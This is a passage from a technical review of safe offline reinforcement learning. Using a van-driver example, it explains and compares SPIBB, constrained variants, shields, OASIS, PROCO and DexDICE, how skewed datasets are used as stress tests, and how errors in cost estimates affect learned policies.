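The small gap has the highest estimated value, but 50 examples are too few, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.05 and puts the remaining 0.95 on the medium gap. The driver's estimated value is 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.13, and SPIBB raises it to 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.24. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the step until nothing changes.

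An ordinary method would always take the small gap and estimate its value at 2.0. If the driver had been lucky on those 50 occasions and the true value was 0.2, that method would get only 0.2. SPIBB would still get 1.15, compared with 1.04 for the driver.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a less strict version of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This version lost the theoretical guarantee but was usually safer and better in their experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the hard threshold with a budget for change, and changes to uncertain actions use more of it. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count, moving probability from the large gap to the small one uses about twice as much budget as moving it to the medium one.

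SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, which the van driver couldn't state. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from the log and reports little loss of performance. It also proves that the guarantee can still hold with respect to the true baseline.

The guarantee is weak at the minimum counts people use. With a minimum count of 10 on the 25-square grid, the theorem gives a ζ well above 100, although no policy can earn more than 1 on that problem. The evidence that SPIBB is safe in practice therefore comes from experiments.

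### Evidence that the recorded policy matters

Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on small problems 100,000 times, generating a new dataset each time. They reported the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%, which shows how poorly a method can perform when the dataset is unlucky.

On the grid, the baseline earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a terrible policy, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them, and the method chose the ones that happened to turn out well. When the data came from a uniformly random policy instead, with the same environment and the same baseline to beat, ordinary learning was safe with 100 trajectories.

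This strongly supports testing on one competent policy. The weakness disappeared because the random policy tried every action often. A researcher who used only those data would have declared the method safe. DSRL's mixtures also contain far more unusual behaviour than one driver's log would, though they aren't random in this way.

The quality of the baseline also affected which methods did best. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, the team set the baseline's reward at different points between that of a random policy and that of the best policy. When it was 10% of the way up, ordinary learning was among the best methods on both average reward and safety, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. At 90%, ordinary learning was still close to the best methods on average reward, but only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

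SPIBB also worked with a neural network on a simulated helicopter, which has infinitely many states. A standard method learned a policy that did much worse than the baseline, while SPIBB beat the baseline on average and, with a minimum count of 8 or more, in the worst 10% of runs.

### Adding a cost constraint

A guarantee on reward doesn't limit cost. The simplest extension is to require the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on reward and on cost separately. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) does this by requiring that, in every state, a change of policy doesn't lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost relative to the baseline.

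They tested it on 100 random constrained problems, in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with pits. They mixed the best policy with random moves to make baselines of four qualities, and recorded between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was slower than the baseline or spent more time in pits. Combining speed and safety into one score led to a high failure rate however much data there was. With suitable settings, the new method kept its failure rate below the permitted 10%, even on the smallest datasets.

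Satija and colleagues also applied it to the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, using what the clinicians did as the baseline. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise, and a separate cost discourages treatments that appear fewer than 10 times in the training data.

| Policy | Estimated survival return | Estimated rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
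| Maximise survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Same aim, with the SPIBB conditions | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The unconstrained policy appears to save far more patients, but it uses treatments for which there is little data, so the estimate of 97.7 may be badly wrong. The constrained policy barely improves on the clinicians. Satija and colleagues warn that these are offline estimates and that none of the policies is ready for use.

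Requiring the program to do no worse than the baseline also differs from requiring it to stay within the limit. The careful driver's cost is 3, so the first rule would forbid any cost above 3, even though the limit is 10. The hasty driver's cost is 12, so the same rule would let the program exceed the limit by 2.

Satija and colleagues show how to use a fixed limit instead. In terms of cost, a new policy passes if

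baseline cost + estimated change + error margin ≤ κ.

With a margin of 2, a program that adds 4 to the careful driver's cost passes, because 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. A program based on the hasty driver passes only if it lowers his estimated cost by at least 4. If the algorithm can't find such a policy, it reports no solution.

In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) check the new policy at the end of training. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected costs are no higher than the current policy's. Their algorithm trains on part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper bound on the new policy's cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm keeps the current policy.

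They tested this on a cart that has to balance a pole, with five runs at each of two learning rates. At the well-chosen rate, an ordinary method learned faster than the checked one. At a rate ten times higher, the ordinary method's cost swung wildly from one update to the next, while the checked method's cost fell steadily. This supports using the check to guard against bad settings, but it doesn't show that the check works with a fixed log, because the cart started from a random policy and collected new data after each update, which the van firm wants to avoid.

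### When the baseline isn't safe

All these methods fall back on the baseline when data are scarce, which is dangerous if the baseline is unsafe. Galesloot and colleagues address this with a shield, a rule that blocks risky actions for both the baseline and the new policy. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions between states are possible. The algorithm then uses the log to estimate an interval for the probability of each transition. It blocks an action if the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal, given those intervals, is too high.

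Each interval extends √(log(2/δ_T) / 2N) on either side of the estimate, where N is the number of times the action was recorded in that state and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. At the roundabout, suppose δ_T is 0.001, the highest acceptable risk is 0.2, and a collision can happen only while the van is entering. The small gap has 50 examples, which gives a margin of 0.28, so the shield blocks it even if none of them ended in a collision. With 400 examples, the medium gap has a margin of 0.10, so the shield allows it at a collision rate of 2%.

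The shield then splits the small gap's probability of 0.05 equally between the other two actions, which gives a safer baseline of 0.575, 0.425 and 0. SPIBB moves all the probability to the medium gap, for an estimated value of 1.2. The value was 1.24 without the shield, so the extra safety lowers the estimated value by 0.04 here.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four problems, the largest a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states. Shielding generally helped most on small datasets, and with enough data the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar rewards. In Pacman, even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with negative reward, which would mean some risk of falling in.

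These results are limited evidence about competent baselines, because the baseline moved at random half the time in three of the problems and 95% of the time in the fourth, a boat near a waterfall. A shield has more bad behaviour to remove from such policies than from a careful driver. Also, the safety measure is the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. Setting a minimum for this probability amounts to limiting expected cost if the only cost is 1 for a crash that ends the trip, but not if costs build up over the trip, as they do when the van follows other vehicles too closely.

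### The share of the gap closed

A test on one competent policy needs a score that shows how much the method added. Where the baseline already meets the cost limit, a natural choice is the share of the available gap that the method closed:

(learned reward − behaviour reward) / (constrained optimum − behaviour reward).

Suppose the behaviour policy earns 80, the learned policy earns 85 and the constrained optimum is 100. The method has closed 5/20, or 25%, of the gap between the behaviour policy and the optimum. If the behaviour policy had earned 40, reaching 85 would have closed 75% of the gap, but the plain score would be 0.85 in both cases. Laroche and colleagues use essentially the same measure, the fraction of the gap closed, for reward without a constraint.

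The measured improvement also depends on the choice of baseline. On NeoRL's running robot, CQL scored 9,346 with 999 "high" trajectories, and the expert scored 12,284. CQL closed 34% of the gap to the expert if the baseline is the noisy recorded policy, which scored 7,836, but 10% if it is the deterministic version of that policy, which scored 9,020.

An error in the estimated optimum distorts the share. If a researcher believed the best safe policy earned 90 when it really earned 100, the 25% in the first example would become 50%. Researchers can compute the optimum exactly on small problems, but on larger ones they usually have to use the best policy they can train in the simulator. Qin and colleagues warn that their experts may not be optimal. On one building-energy dataset, PLAS earned 54,742 and the expert earned 50,350, which gives PLAS a share of 135%.

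The measure also fails for the hasty driver, who earns 95 at a cost of 12. A program that earns 90 at a cost of 9 has done something useful, but its share is negative. A learned policy that exceeds the cost limit shouldn't get a share, however much reward it earns.

### Objections and replies

A good baseline leaves little room for improvement, so differences between methods can be hard to detect. If the reward per trip has a standard deviation of 30 and a researcher tests two policies on 20 trips each, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5, which is too large to reliably detect a real difference of 5. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 takes nearly 300 trips per policy, even ignoring variation between training runs.

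A researcher with a simulator can usually run those trips. A method can also do much worse than a competent baseline, and failures that large are easy to detect. MOPO's return on the running robot's "high" data was less than a third of the deterministic policy's, a gap that takes fewer than 300 trips to detect. This kind of test is better at finding methods that damage a working policy than at ranking those that improve it slightly.

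A more serious difficulty is that safe improvement from a fixed dataset implicitly requires a baseline that explores enough, as Daoudi and colleagues note. If the driver always does the same thing at the roundabout, his probability for every other action is 0, so SPIBB copies those zeros and returns his own policy. SPIBB's share of the gap is then 0%, even though the algorithm worked correctly.

Defenders can reply that leaving the driver's policy alone is right in that case, and that the firm needs to know which methods would change it anyway. That is reasonable, but a test on such a log can't distinguish SPIBB from plain copying, so a useful test also needs logs with some variety. CQL's 11 wins on the 17 "high" NeoRL datasets suggest that ordinary noise may provide this variety, although each dataset combined three policies. In a small simulator, the researcher can also check beforehand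 whether any policy limited to well-recorded actions would beat the baseline.

The baseline may also be less safe than people assume. A fixed limit and a shield both help, but they can leave the firm with no solution or an overly cautious one. The firm can check the driver's average cost, because his recorded trips are a direct sample of it. Over 1,000 trips with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 0.3, small enough to distinguish a cost of 3 from a limit of 10. The average is much less informative about what he does in the few dozen near-accidents in the log, where SPIBB is most likely to copy him.

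## The case for testing on deliberately skewed data

A researcher can also distort a dataset on purpose, for example by deleting every safe trip that earned a high reward, and check which methods still produce a safe policy. The main argument for such stress tests is that a broad dataset can hide a weakness, because a method that fails without safe, high-reward trips will still score well if the data contain plenty of them.

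CDT, for example, had an average normalised cost of 0.79 on DSRL's drone-running task, over limits of 10, 20 and 40. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) trained it on a version of that dataset with few safe trips, at a limit of 20, and its cost was 7.56. The difference in limits can't explain the increase, because an average of 0.79 over three limits means the cost at any one of them was at most 2.4.

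Ordinary data collection can produce similar skews. If the van firm pays its drivers per delivery, the most rewarding trips will probably be the risky ones. If a supervisor in the passenger seat brakes before every collision, the log will contain no collisions. If a sensor fails, the log may show dangerous trips as safe. The firm may not know which of these has happened, so it has reason to want a method that works in all three cases.

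Skewing a dataset is also a cleaner experiment than switching to another dataset. The task, simulator and cost limit stay the same, so if a method becomes unsafe, the change in the data is the likely cause.

### DSRL's filters

Liu and colleagues supply filters that produce these skews. Lines at the midpoints of the cost and reward axes would divide the cost-reward plot into quarters.

- To make a **tempting** dataset, the filter deletes the quarter with low cost and high reward. The high-reward trajectories that remain all have high costs.
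- To make a **low-reward** dataset, it deletes the quarter with high cost and high reward. The safest high-reward trajectories stay in.
- To make an **outlier** dataset, it deletes nothing. It picks 0, 1, 5 or 10% of the high-cost trajectories and changes their labels, so that each appears to have a cost under the limit and a high reward. The recorded actions stay the same.

The halfway point on the cost axis depends on the dataset, not the cost limit. In the Bullet task where a ball follows a circle, recorded costs go up to 80, so the halfway point is 40, which equals the loosest limit. In the Safety-Gymnasium car task with costs up to 400, the halfway point is 200, two and a half times the loosest limit, so the tempting filter also deletes trajectories that are unsafe even under the loosest limit.

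The tempting datasets usually produced policies with high rewards and high costs in the Bullet tasks. The low-reward datasets tended to reduce costs. Liu and colleagues expected both results and conclude that researchers can adjust a problem's difficulty by changing the shape of the data.

Outliers seriously harmed some methods. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose as the share of outliers increased. Outliers could also harm methods such as BC-Safe that select trajectories by their labels. Suppose a log has 300 trips under the limit and 400 with high costs. If 10% of the high-cost trips are outliers labelled as safe, 40 dangerous trips join the 300 safe ones, and about 12% of what BC-Safe copies is dangerous driving. CDT could be affected even more, because it is conditioned on high reward and low cost, and the outliers appear to have both.

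### Safe dataset mismatch

Yao and colleagues offer a general explanation of why skewed data cause trouble. A method that stays close to the behaviour policy tends to inherit its faults. The authors use the name "safe dataset mismatch" for the gap between the behaviour policy and the best policy at a given cost limit. They define two kinds of mismatch:

- A behaviour policy is tempting if its expected reward is higher than the constrained optimum. It must then break the limit, because no safe policy can earn that much.
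- It is conservative if both its expected reward and its expected cost are lower than those of the best safe policy.

If the best safe policy earns a reward of 100 and uses most of its cost allowance of 10, the careful driver, with a reward of 70 and a cost of 3, is conservative. The hasty driver, with a reward of 95 and a cost of 12, isn't tempting, because his reward is below 100, and isn't conservative, because his cost is over the limit. The definitions therefore leave out a very plausible kind of reasonably good data, where the driver is slightly unsafe and still earns less than a safe policy could.

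Yao and colleagues also derive a bound on how much a mismatch can matter:

|cost of learned policy − cost of best policy| ≤ (2·C_max / (1 − γ)) × (D_states + D_actions).

C_max is the largest cost of a single step, and γ discounts later costs. D_states measures how much the states in the log differ from those the best policy would visit, and D_actions measures how much the learned policy's actions differ from the best policy's. Each is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

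If the cost per step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 200. Distances adding up to 0.05 then allow a difference in cost of 10, as large as the van firm's whole limit. This is a worst case. The derivation also assumes that the states the learned policy visits lie between those in the log and those of the best policy, which may not hold for a policy that has gone badly wrong.

### Reshaping the data

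Yao and colleagues made four kinds of dataset from DSRL's data. The full dataset is unfiltered, the tempting one has few safe trajectories, the conservative one lacks rewarding trajectories, and the hybrid one has few trajectories with medium reward and medium cost.

The first approach was to give more weight in training to the trajectories the method was meant to learn from. This worked on the full dataset but not on the tempting one, because weighting can't replace missing trajectories.

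Their method, OASIS, instead generates new data. It trains a diffusion model on stretches of 32 recorded states labelled with their reward and cost. The model learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences. To generate a new stretch, OASIS gives the model a real recorded state to start from, a high target reward and a target cost that suits the limit. A second model infers which action would lead from each generated state to the next, and further models estimate the rewards and costs. An ordinary offline safe method, BCQ-Lag, then trains on the generated data. For the van, OASIS might combine one driver's cautious approach to a junction with another's brisk driving afterwards.

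These results are for six tempting datasets at a cost limit of 20, with normalised reward listed before normalised cost. FISOR, which also appeared in the tests at low cost limits, tries to identify the states from which a policy can avoid every future violation.

| Task | BCQ-Lag | CDT | FISOR | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-run | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.35 / 1.56 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| Car-run | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
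| Drone-run | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| Ball-circle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| Car-circle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.71 / 2.39 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Drone-circle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.17 / 1.08 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

The comparison between BCQ-Lag and OASIS is the most informative, because OASIS uses BCQ-Lag as its learner. BCQ-Lag was unsafe on all six tasks with the tempting data and safe on all six with the generated data. It lost very little reward on the ball-circle and car-circle tasks. This is strong evidence that the data caused most of the failures.

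OASIS's results are less impressive on the running tasks. On the car-run task, CDT was also safe and earned more reward, which contradicts Yao and colleagues' claim that only OASIS learns safe and rewarding policies. On the drone-run task, OASIS was safe but earned a reward of only 0.13. On the car-circle task, its average cost over three training runs was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

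Yao and colleagues also tested the methods on full, conservative and hybrid datasets for the ball-circle and car-circle tasks, with several cost limits. They report that most methods other than OASIS still failed to learn a safe policy, and that OASIS earned the highest reward of any safe method. Because a method can fail on the full data too, a researcher needs results on both the full and the tempting data to judge whether the skew caused a failure.

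### Learning cost without violations

A log from a very safe operation has the opposite problem, because it contains few or no examples of what to avoid. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets with few or no violations, under a hard constraint that the policy should never enter an unsafe state.

If every recorded cost is 0, a method that learns costs from the log will predict 0 everywhere, even in situations that are safe now but certain to end badly. Suppose the van is 10 metres behind a stopped lorry at 80 km/h, and the supervisor takes over. No collision happens, so every recorded cost is 0, although the van would have hit the lorry if he hadn't intervened.

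Some methods look for such situations by learning a feasibility value, V(s), which is positive if a violation is unavoidable from state s. Let h(s) be −1 in a safe state and +1 in an unsafe one. The method repeatedly updates its estimate towards

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the next state under the best available action. With γ at 0.9, a collision state has a value of 1. One step before an unavoidable collision, the value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and two steps before, it is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. The warning spreads backwards from the collision. If the log contains no collisions, every h(s) is −1, every V(s) is also −1, and there is no warning to spread.

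The warning also gets weaker the more steps a state is from the collision. Seven steps before, the value is about −0.04, so the method wrongly treats the state as safe. A larger γ helps, and so does marking states as unsafe slightly before the real danger begins.

### How PROCO makes unsafe examples

PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, supplies the missing examples in several steps.

1. It trains several models on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action.
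2. A large language model receives a written description of the constraint and writes a cost function that is stricter than the real rule.
3. PROCO checks this function on 100 unsafe transitions and on the safe log. The function should catch all the unsafe transitions and mark between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe. If it doesn't, the language model tries again.
4. Starting from recorded states, PROCO runs the current policy for a few steps in the learned models, with some noise in the actions. It keeps only the simulated trajectories that contain a violation, and uses them to learn feasibility.

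In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. The first cost function marked 2% of the safe data as unsafe, the second marked 40%, and the third increased the required distance to 0.45 metres.

PROCO doesn't use the simulated trajectories to estimate rewards or to train the policy directly. When Xue and colleagues used all the simulated data for these purposes as well, the policy stayed safe but its reward fell significantly. Removing the learned models, and with them the simulated violations, made the policies much less safe.

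Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using DSRL data with all violations removed. They added it to three existing methods and trained them to avoid all cost, but counted a task as safe if the average cost was at most 10. This table gives the average normalised reward and cost, and the number of safe tasks.

| Method | Without PROCO | Safe tasks | With PROCO | Safe tasks |
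|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

The improvement in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. With PROCO, FISOR's reward was below 0.1 on seven of the 15 tasks where it was safe. On one button-pressing task its reward was zero, so it was safe but did nothing useful. The safety gain comes partly from information outside the log, namely the written description of the constraint and the 100 unsafe transitions.

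Xue and colleagues prove that if the original method considers a recorded state unsafe, adding PROCO won't make that state appear safe. They conclude that PROCO won't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. But a more cautious estimate of danger doesn't guarantee a safer policy. On the walking robot, CAPS's cost rose from 0.39 to 2.83 with PROCO, and LSPC's rose from 0.00 to 2.08.

Plain behaviour cloning was also unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of about 44 against the limit of 10, even though its training data contained no violations. Small copying errors can take a policy into states the data don't cover. Xue and colleagues also kept states from which a violation was unavoidable, so the policy could learn to approach a hazard from data that left out the violation itself.

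### Separating safety from performance

Deleting trajectories changes both the safety and the performance of the remaining data, so it's hard to tell which change affected the result. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) use a more controlled design for some of their tests in *DexDICE*. For each task, they train four policies, one for each combination of safe or unsafe behaviour and high or medium performance. They then mix recordings of these policies in chosen proportions.

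| | High performance | Medium performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | What the van firm wants | The careful driver |
| **Unsafe** | The hasty driver | A driver who is both slow and dangerous |

DexDICE is an imitation method that uses no numerical rewards or costs. It learns from a small set of safe demonstrations, a small set of high-performing ones and a larger unlabelled set. It is trained to match the high-performing demonstrations while using only actions that appear in the safe ones.

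Suppose a careful driver at a roundabout waits for a large gap 80% of the time and takes a medium gap 20% of the time. A faster driver takes medium and small gaps equally often. A method that stays close to the careful driver's frequencies will mostly wait for large gaps. DexDICE's rule allows any action the careful driver takes, however rarely, so the closest it can get to the faster driver is to take medium gaps every time.

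Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE and other methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using two sets of demonstrations. The safe set mixed safe-high and safe-medium behaviour, and the high-performing set mixed safe-high and unsafe-high. They varied the share of safe-high behaviour in each set from 5% to 95% while keeping it at 50% in the other. DexDICE stayed safe and earned high rewards until only 5% of the high-performing demonstrations were safe, whereas the other methods got much worse as the share of safe-high behaviour fell. DexDICE also struggled with just two safe demonstrations, which were too few to show reliably which actions were safe.

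This failure matters for the two drivers who share a van, because neither driver provides safe-high demonstrations. DexDICE needs some overlap between what the two drivers do, and their log may not contain enough.

With 10 demonstrations of each kind, DexDICE was safe on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks and earned the highest reward of any safe method on 19. A simpler variant that stays close to the frequencies in the safe demonstrations was safe on 32, but earned lower average rewards in all three simulators. These counts shouldn't be compared with B2R's 35, because DexDICE is given labels showing which demonstrations are safe, while an offline safe reinforcement learning method like B2R is given numerical costs and a limit to meet.

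The experimental design is easier to reuse. A researcher could add rewards and costs to the four types of data, give them to any offline safe method, and measure separately how it responds to unsafe and to mediocre behaviour. The main drawback is having to train four policies for every task, which is why Seo and colleagues used only six.

### Which skews resemble competent behaviour?

Safe-medium data match the careful driver most closely, because they come from a policy that behaves that way. OASIS's definition of a conservative policy also fits him, but the conservative dataset is a broad mixture of data from many different policies, with the rewarding part removed.

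Despite its name, the low-reward dataset is a poor match for the careful driver's log, because it keeps the trajectories with high reward and low cost that the log lacks. It also removes risky trajectories that might mislead a method, so it's mostly an easier version of the full dataset. Doing well on it therefore doesn't show that a method can improve on a careful driver.

Safe-only data resemble a careful driver's log but differ in two important ways. First, PROCO's datasets contain no cost, while the careful driver averages a cost of 3 per trip. His 1,000 trips therefore include about 3,000 costly seconds, from which a method can learn the cost of driving close to other vehicles, although few of them will show a serious near-accident. Second, the PROCO datasets come from policies that did commit violations. Removing a crash from a reckless driver's log still leaves the seconds before it,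 when he wasn't driving carefully.

A test on a real robot suggests that copying careful behaviour can still lead to failures and safety violations. Seo and colleagues had a person steer a mobile robot around obstacles with a joystick, cautiously in some runs and aggressively in others. A policy that copied only the cautious runs reached the goal in eight of 10 trials and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. DexDICE succeeded in all 10 without a violation and took less than half as long. With so few trials, though, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in nine. But the cautious runs came from a competent human, so they are closer to the van firm's situation than most simulated data.

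Tempting datasets are more extreme than the hasty driver's log. Behaviour cloning had a normalised cost between 1.5 and 3.5 on the six tempting datasets, while the hasty driver's normalised cost is 1.2. His log probably includes many trips just under the limit, which a method can learn from. Tempting datasets better represent a company where the safe drivers are slow and the fast ones are far over the limit.

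Outliers could appear in any log, since sensors fail for good drivers too. But the DSRL filter relabels a share of the high-cost trajectories, so its effect depends on how many there are. If only 20 of the careful driver's 1,000 trips exceed the cost limit, the strongest setting relabels two. A method that fails when 10% of the dangerous trips in a reckless driver's dataset look safe might still work on the careful driver's log.

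### Does robustness to one skew predict robustness to another?

The evidence suggests it doesn't. FISOR was safe on five of the six tempting datasets, but it was too cautious and usually earned low rewards. It was safe on none of the 17 datasets without violations, where it was the least safe of the three methods in the PROCO table.

Those tests used different tasks and cost limits, so the comparison isn't controlled. But Xue and colleagues also tested FISOR on a single task, in which a four-legged robot follows a circle. With a large amount of unsafe data, FISOR performed comparably to PROCO, which had no violations. Without unsafe data, FISOR committed many violations. It needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which are plentiful in tempting data but missing from safe-only data.

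CDT shows the same pattern in a different pair of tests. It performed well when Liu and colleagues reduced the amount of data, but exceeded the limit on five of the six tempting datasets. A method that can learn from a few good trajectories may still fail when many bad ones have higher rewards.

Even the benefit of a remedy can depend on how skewed the data are. Xue and colleagues restored 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of the unsafe data. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. With all of the unsafe data restored, PROCO was still safer but earned less reward, so the choice depended on how much safety mattered relative to reward. A firm whose log contains many violations might reasonably prefer FISOR alone, but a firm with very few would be taking a serious risk in using it alone.

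Running many stress tests is useful because each can reveal a different weakness. But a method can pass by acting so cautiously that it earns little reward, as FISOR often did on tempting data and PROCO did on several tasks, so the results need to include reward. A count of stress tests passed would also give a tempting dataset as much weight as a safe-medium one. For the careful driver's firm, the safe-medium result is far more relevant, and a method that fails on tempting data may still be the best one for the firm's log.

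## Why methods respond differently to the same data

Methods such as FISOR and CDT can do well on one kind of skewed data and badly on another, partly because they use the data differently. Some copy the recorded actions, some estimate costs from the data, and some use it mainly to rule actions out.

An example with a single decision shows the consequences. Suppose the driver makes only one choice per trip, while behind a slow lorry, and the cost limit κ is 1.

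| Action | Reward | Cost | Driver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Overtake on a straight | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Overtake on a bend | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |

The driver's average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 and his average cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7, so his log is safe but suboptimal. The best policy within the cost limit of 1 is to always overtake on the straight, which gives a reward of 2.0 at a cost of 1. Overtaking on the bend a quarter of the time and staying behind otherwise has the same average cost, but an average reward of only 1.75.

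### Copying the log

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to give the recorded actions as high a probability as possible, and ignores both reward and cost. BC-All therefore takes each action as often as the driver does. Because he drives safely, the policy is also safe, with the same reward of 1.6 and cost of 0.7.

BC-Safe first deletes every trip with a cost above 1, which removes the overtakes on the bend. In two-thirds of the remaining trips the driver stays behind, and in one-third the driver overtakes on the straight, for an average reward of 1.33 and an average cost of 0.33. The resulting policy is worse than the driver's original policy, which already met the limit. This happens because BC-Safe applies the limit to each trip separately, whereas the limit is on the average cost, and the driver overtook on the bend rarely enough to stay within it.

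The filter is much more useful when the driver is more reckless. If his shares were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, BC-All would earn 2.8 at a cost of 2.3, while BC-Safe would earn 1.6 at a cost of 0.6.

Copying only the trips near the limit would reach the optimum here, because it would select the overtakes on the straight. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues tested this approach and another that copies only the trajectories near the highest reward at each cost. Neither was safe on all their tasks, but BC-Safe was. A policy that copies trajectories right at the limit probably has too little margin for its copying errors.

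### Putting a price on cost

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag try to do better than the recorded behaviour by estimating what each action leads to. They learn one value function for reward, as described earlier, and another for cost in the same way, with these targets:

Q_r(s, a) → r + γ·Q_r(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) → c + γ·Q_c(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the new policy's action in the next state s′. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rest of this approach as choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward from those that keep the estimated cost within the limit and stay close to the behaviour policy.

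These methods enforce the cost limit by maximising Q_r − λ·Q_c, where λ is the weight on cost. They raise λ when the estimated cost is over the limit and lower it when the estimated cost is under. In the example, staying behind scores 1, the straight scores 2 − λ and the bend scores 4 − 4λ. The bend scores highest when λ is below 2/3, the straight when λ is between 2/3 and 1, and staying behind when λ is above 1. If the estimates are accurate, a suitable λ leads to the constrained optimum.

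BCQ and BEAR, the underlying offline methods, differ in how they stay close to the data. BCQ learns to generate actions like the recorded ones and then adjusts them slightly. BEAR penalises a statistical distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

Keeping a new policy close to the driver's behaviour can make it take a risky action more often. Suppose the new policy may move at most 0.1 of the driver's probability from one action to another. The best policy within this limit stays behind with probability 0.50, overtakes on the straight with probability 0.33 and overtakes on the bend with probability 0.17, for a reward of 1.83 at a cost of 1. It overtakes on the bend more often than the driver did, although the best policy without the limit never does so. This happens because little probability can be moved, and moving it to the riskiest action brings the largest gain per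 unit.

Xu and colleagues point out that the cost limit and the closeness constraint can conflict when the data include unsafe behaviour. The rasher driver's cost is 2.3, and moving 0.1 of his probability from the bend to staying behind lowers it only to 1.9, so no policy satisfies both constraints. In their experiments, BEAR-Lag used a separate adjustable penalty weight for each constraint, and the two weights rose alternately until the penalties overwhelmed the reward. BCQ-Lag's results fluctuated during training for a similar reason.

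The careful driver's policy satisfies both constraints, so this conflict doesn't arise in his data. Poor results for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on mixed data are therefore not evidence that these methods would do badly on data like his.

### Errors near the limit

The driver overtook on the bend in only 10% of his trips, so the method has the fewest examples for estimating the cost of doing so. If it estimates that cost as 2 instead of 4, overtaking on the bend scores 4 − 2λ, which is higher than the score for overtaking on the straight whenever λ is below 2. At λ = 1.5, overtaking on the bend ties with staying behind, and overtaking on the straight scores less than either.

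According to these estimates, the best policy stays behind half the time and overtakes on the bend the other half, with a reward of 2.5 and an estimated cost of 1. Its real cost is 2, twice the limit.

An error of the same size in the reward does much less damage. If the method estimates the reward for overtaking on the bend as 6 instead of 4, overtaking there a quarter of the time and staying behind otherwise appears to earn 2.25 but really earns 1.75. This is 0.25 below the optimum, but the cost is still exactly 1.

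A constant error in reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the same error in cost leads to the wrong λ, as the CDT paper notes. If the method underestimates every policy's cost by 0.5, it chooses a policy that earns 2.33 at a real cost of 1.5. If it overestimates every cost by 0.5, it chooses one that earns 1.5, less than the driver, at a real cost of 0.5.

These errors matter because the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit. If κ were 5, the best policy would always overtake on the bend at a cost of 4, and an error of 0.5 in either direction would not change that policy. A log from a careful driver gives a method some protection, because a policy that stays close to his behaviour starts well below the limit. In the example, if the method may move only 0.1 of the probability, estimating the bend's cost as 2 leads to a real cost of 1.1 instead of 2.

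A researcher who tests a method only on data from careful behaviour may never find out that its cost estimates are poor, because the policy doesn't get close enough to the cost limit for the errors to matter.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues designed CPQ to avoid having one constraint for cost and another for closeness. It has three steps.

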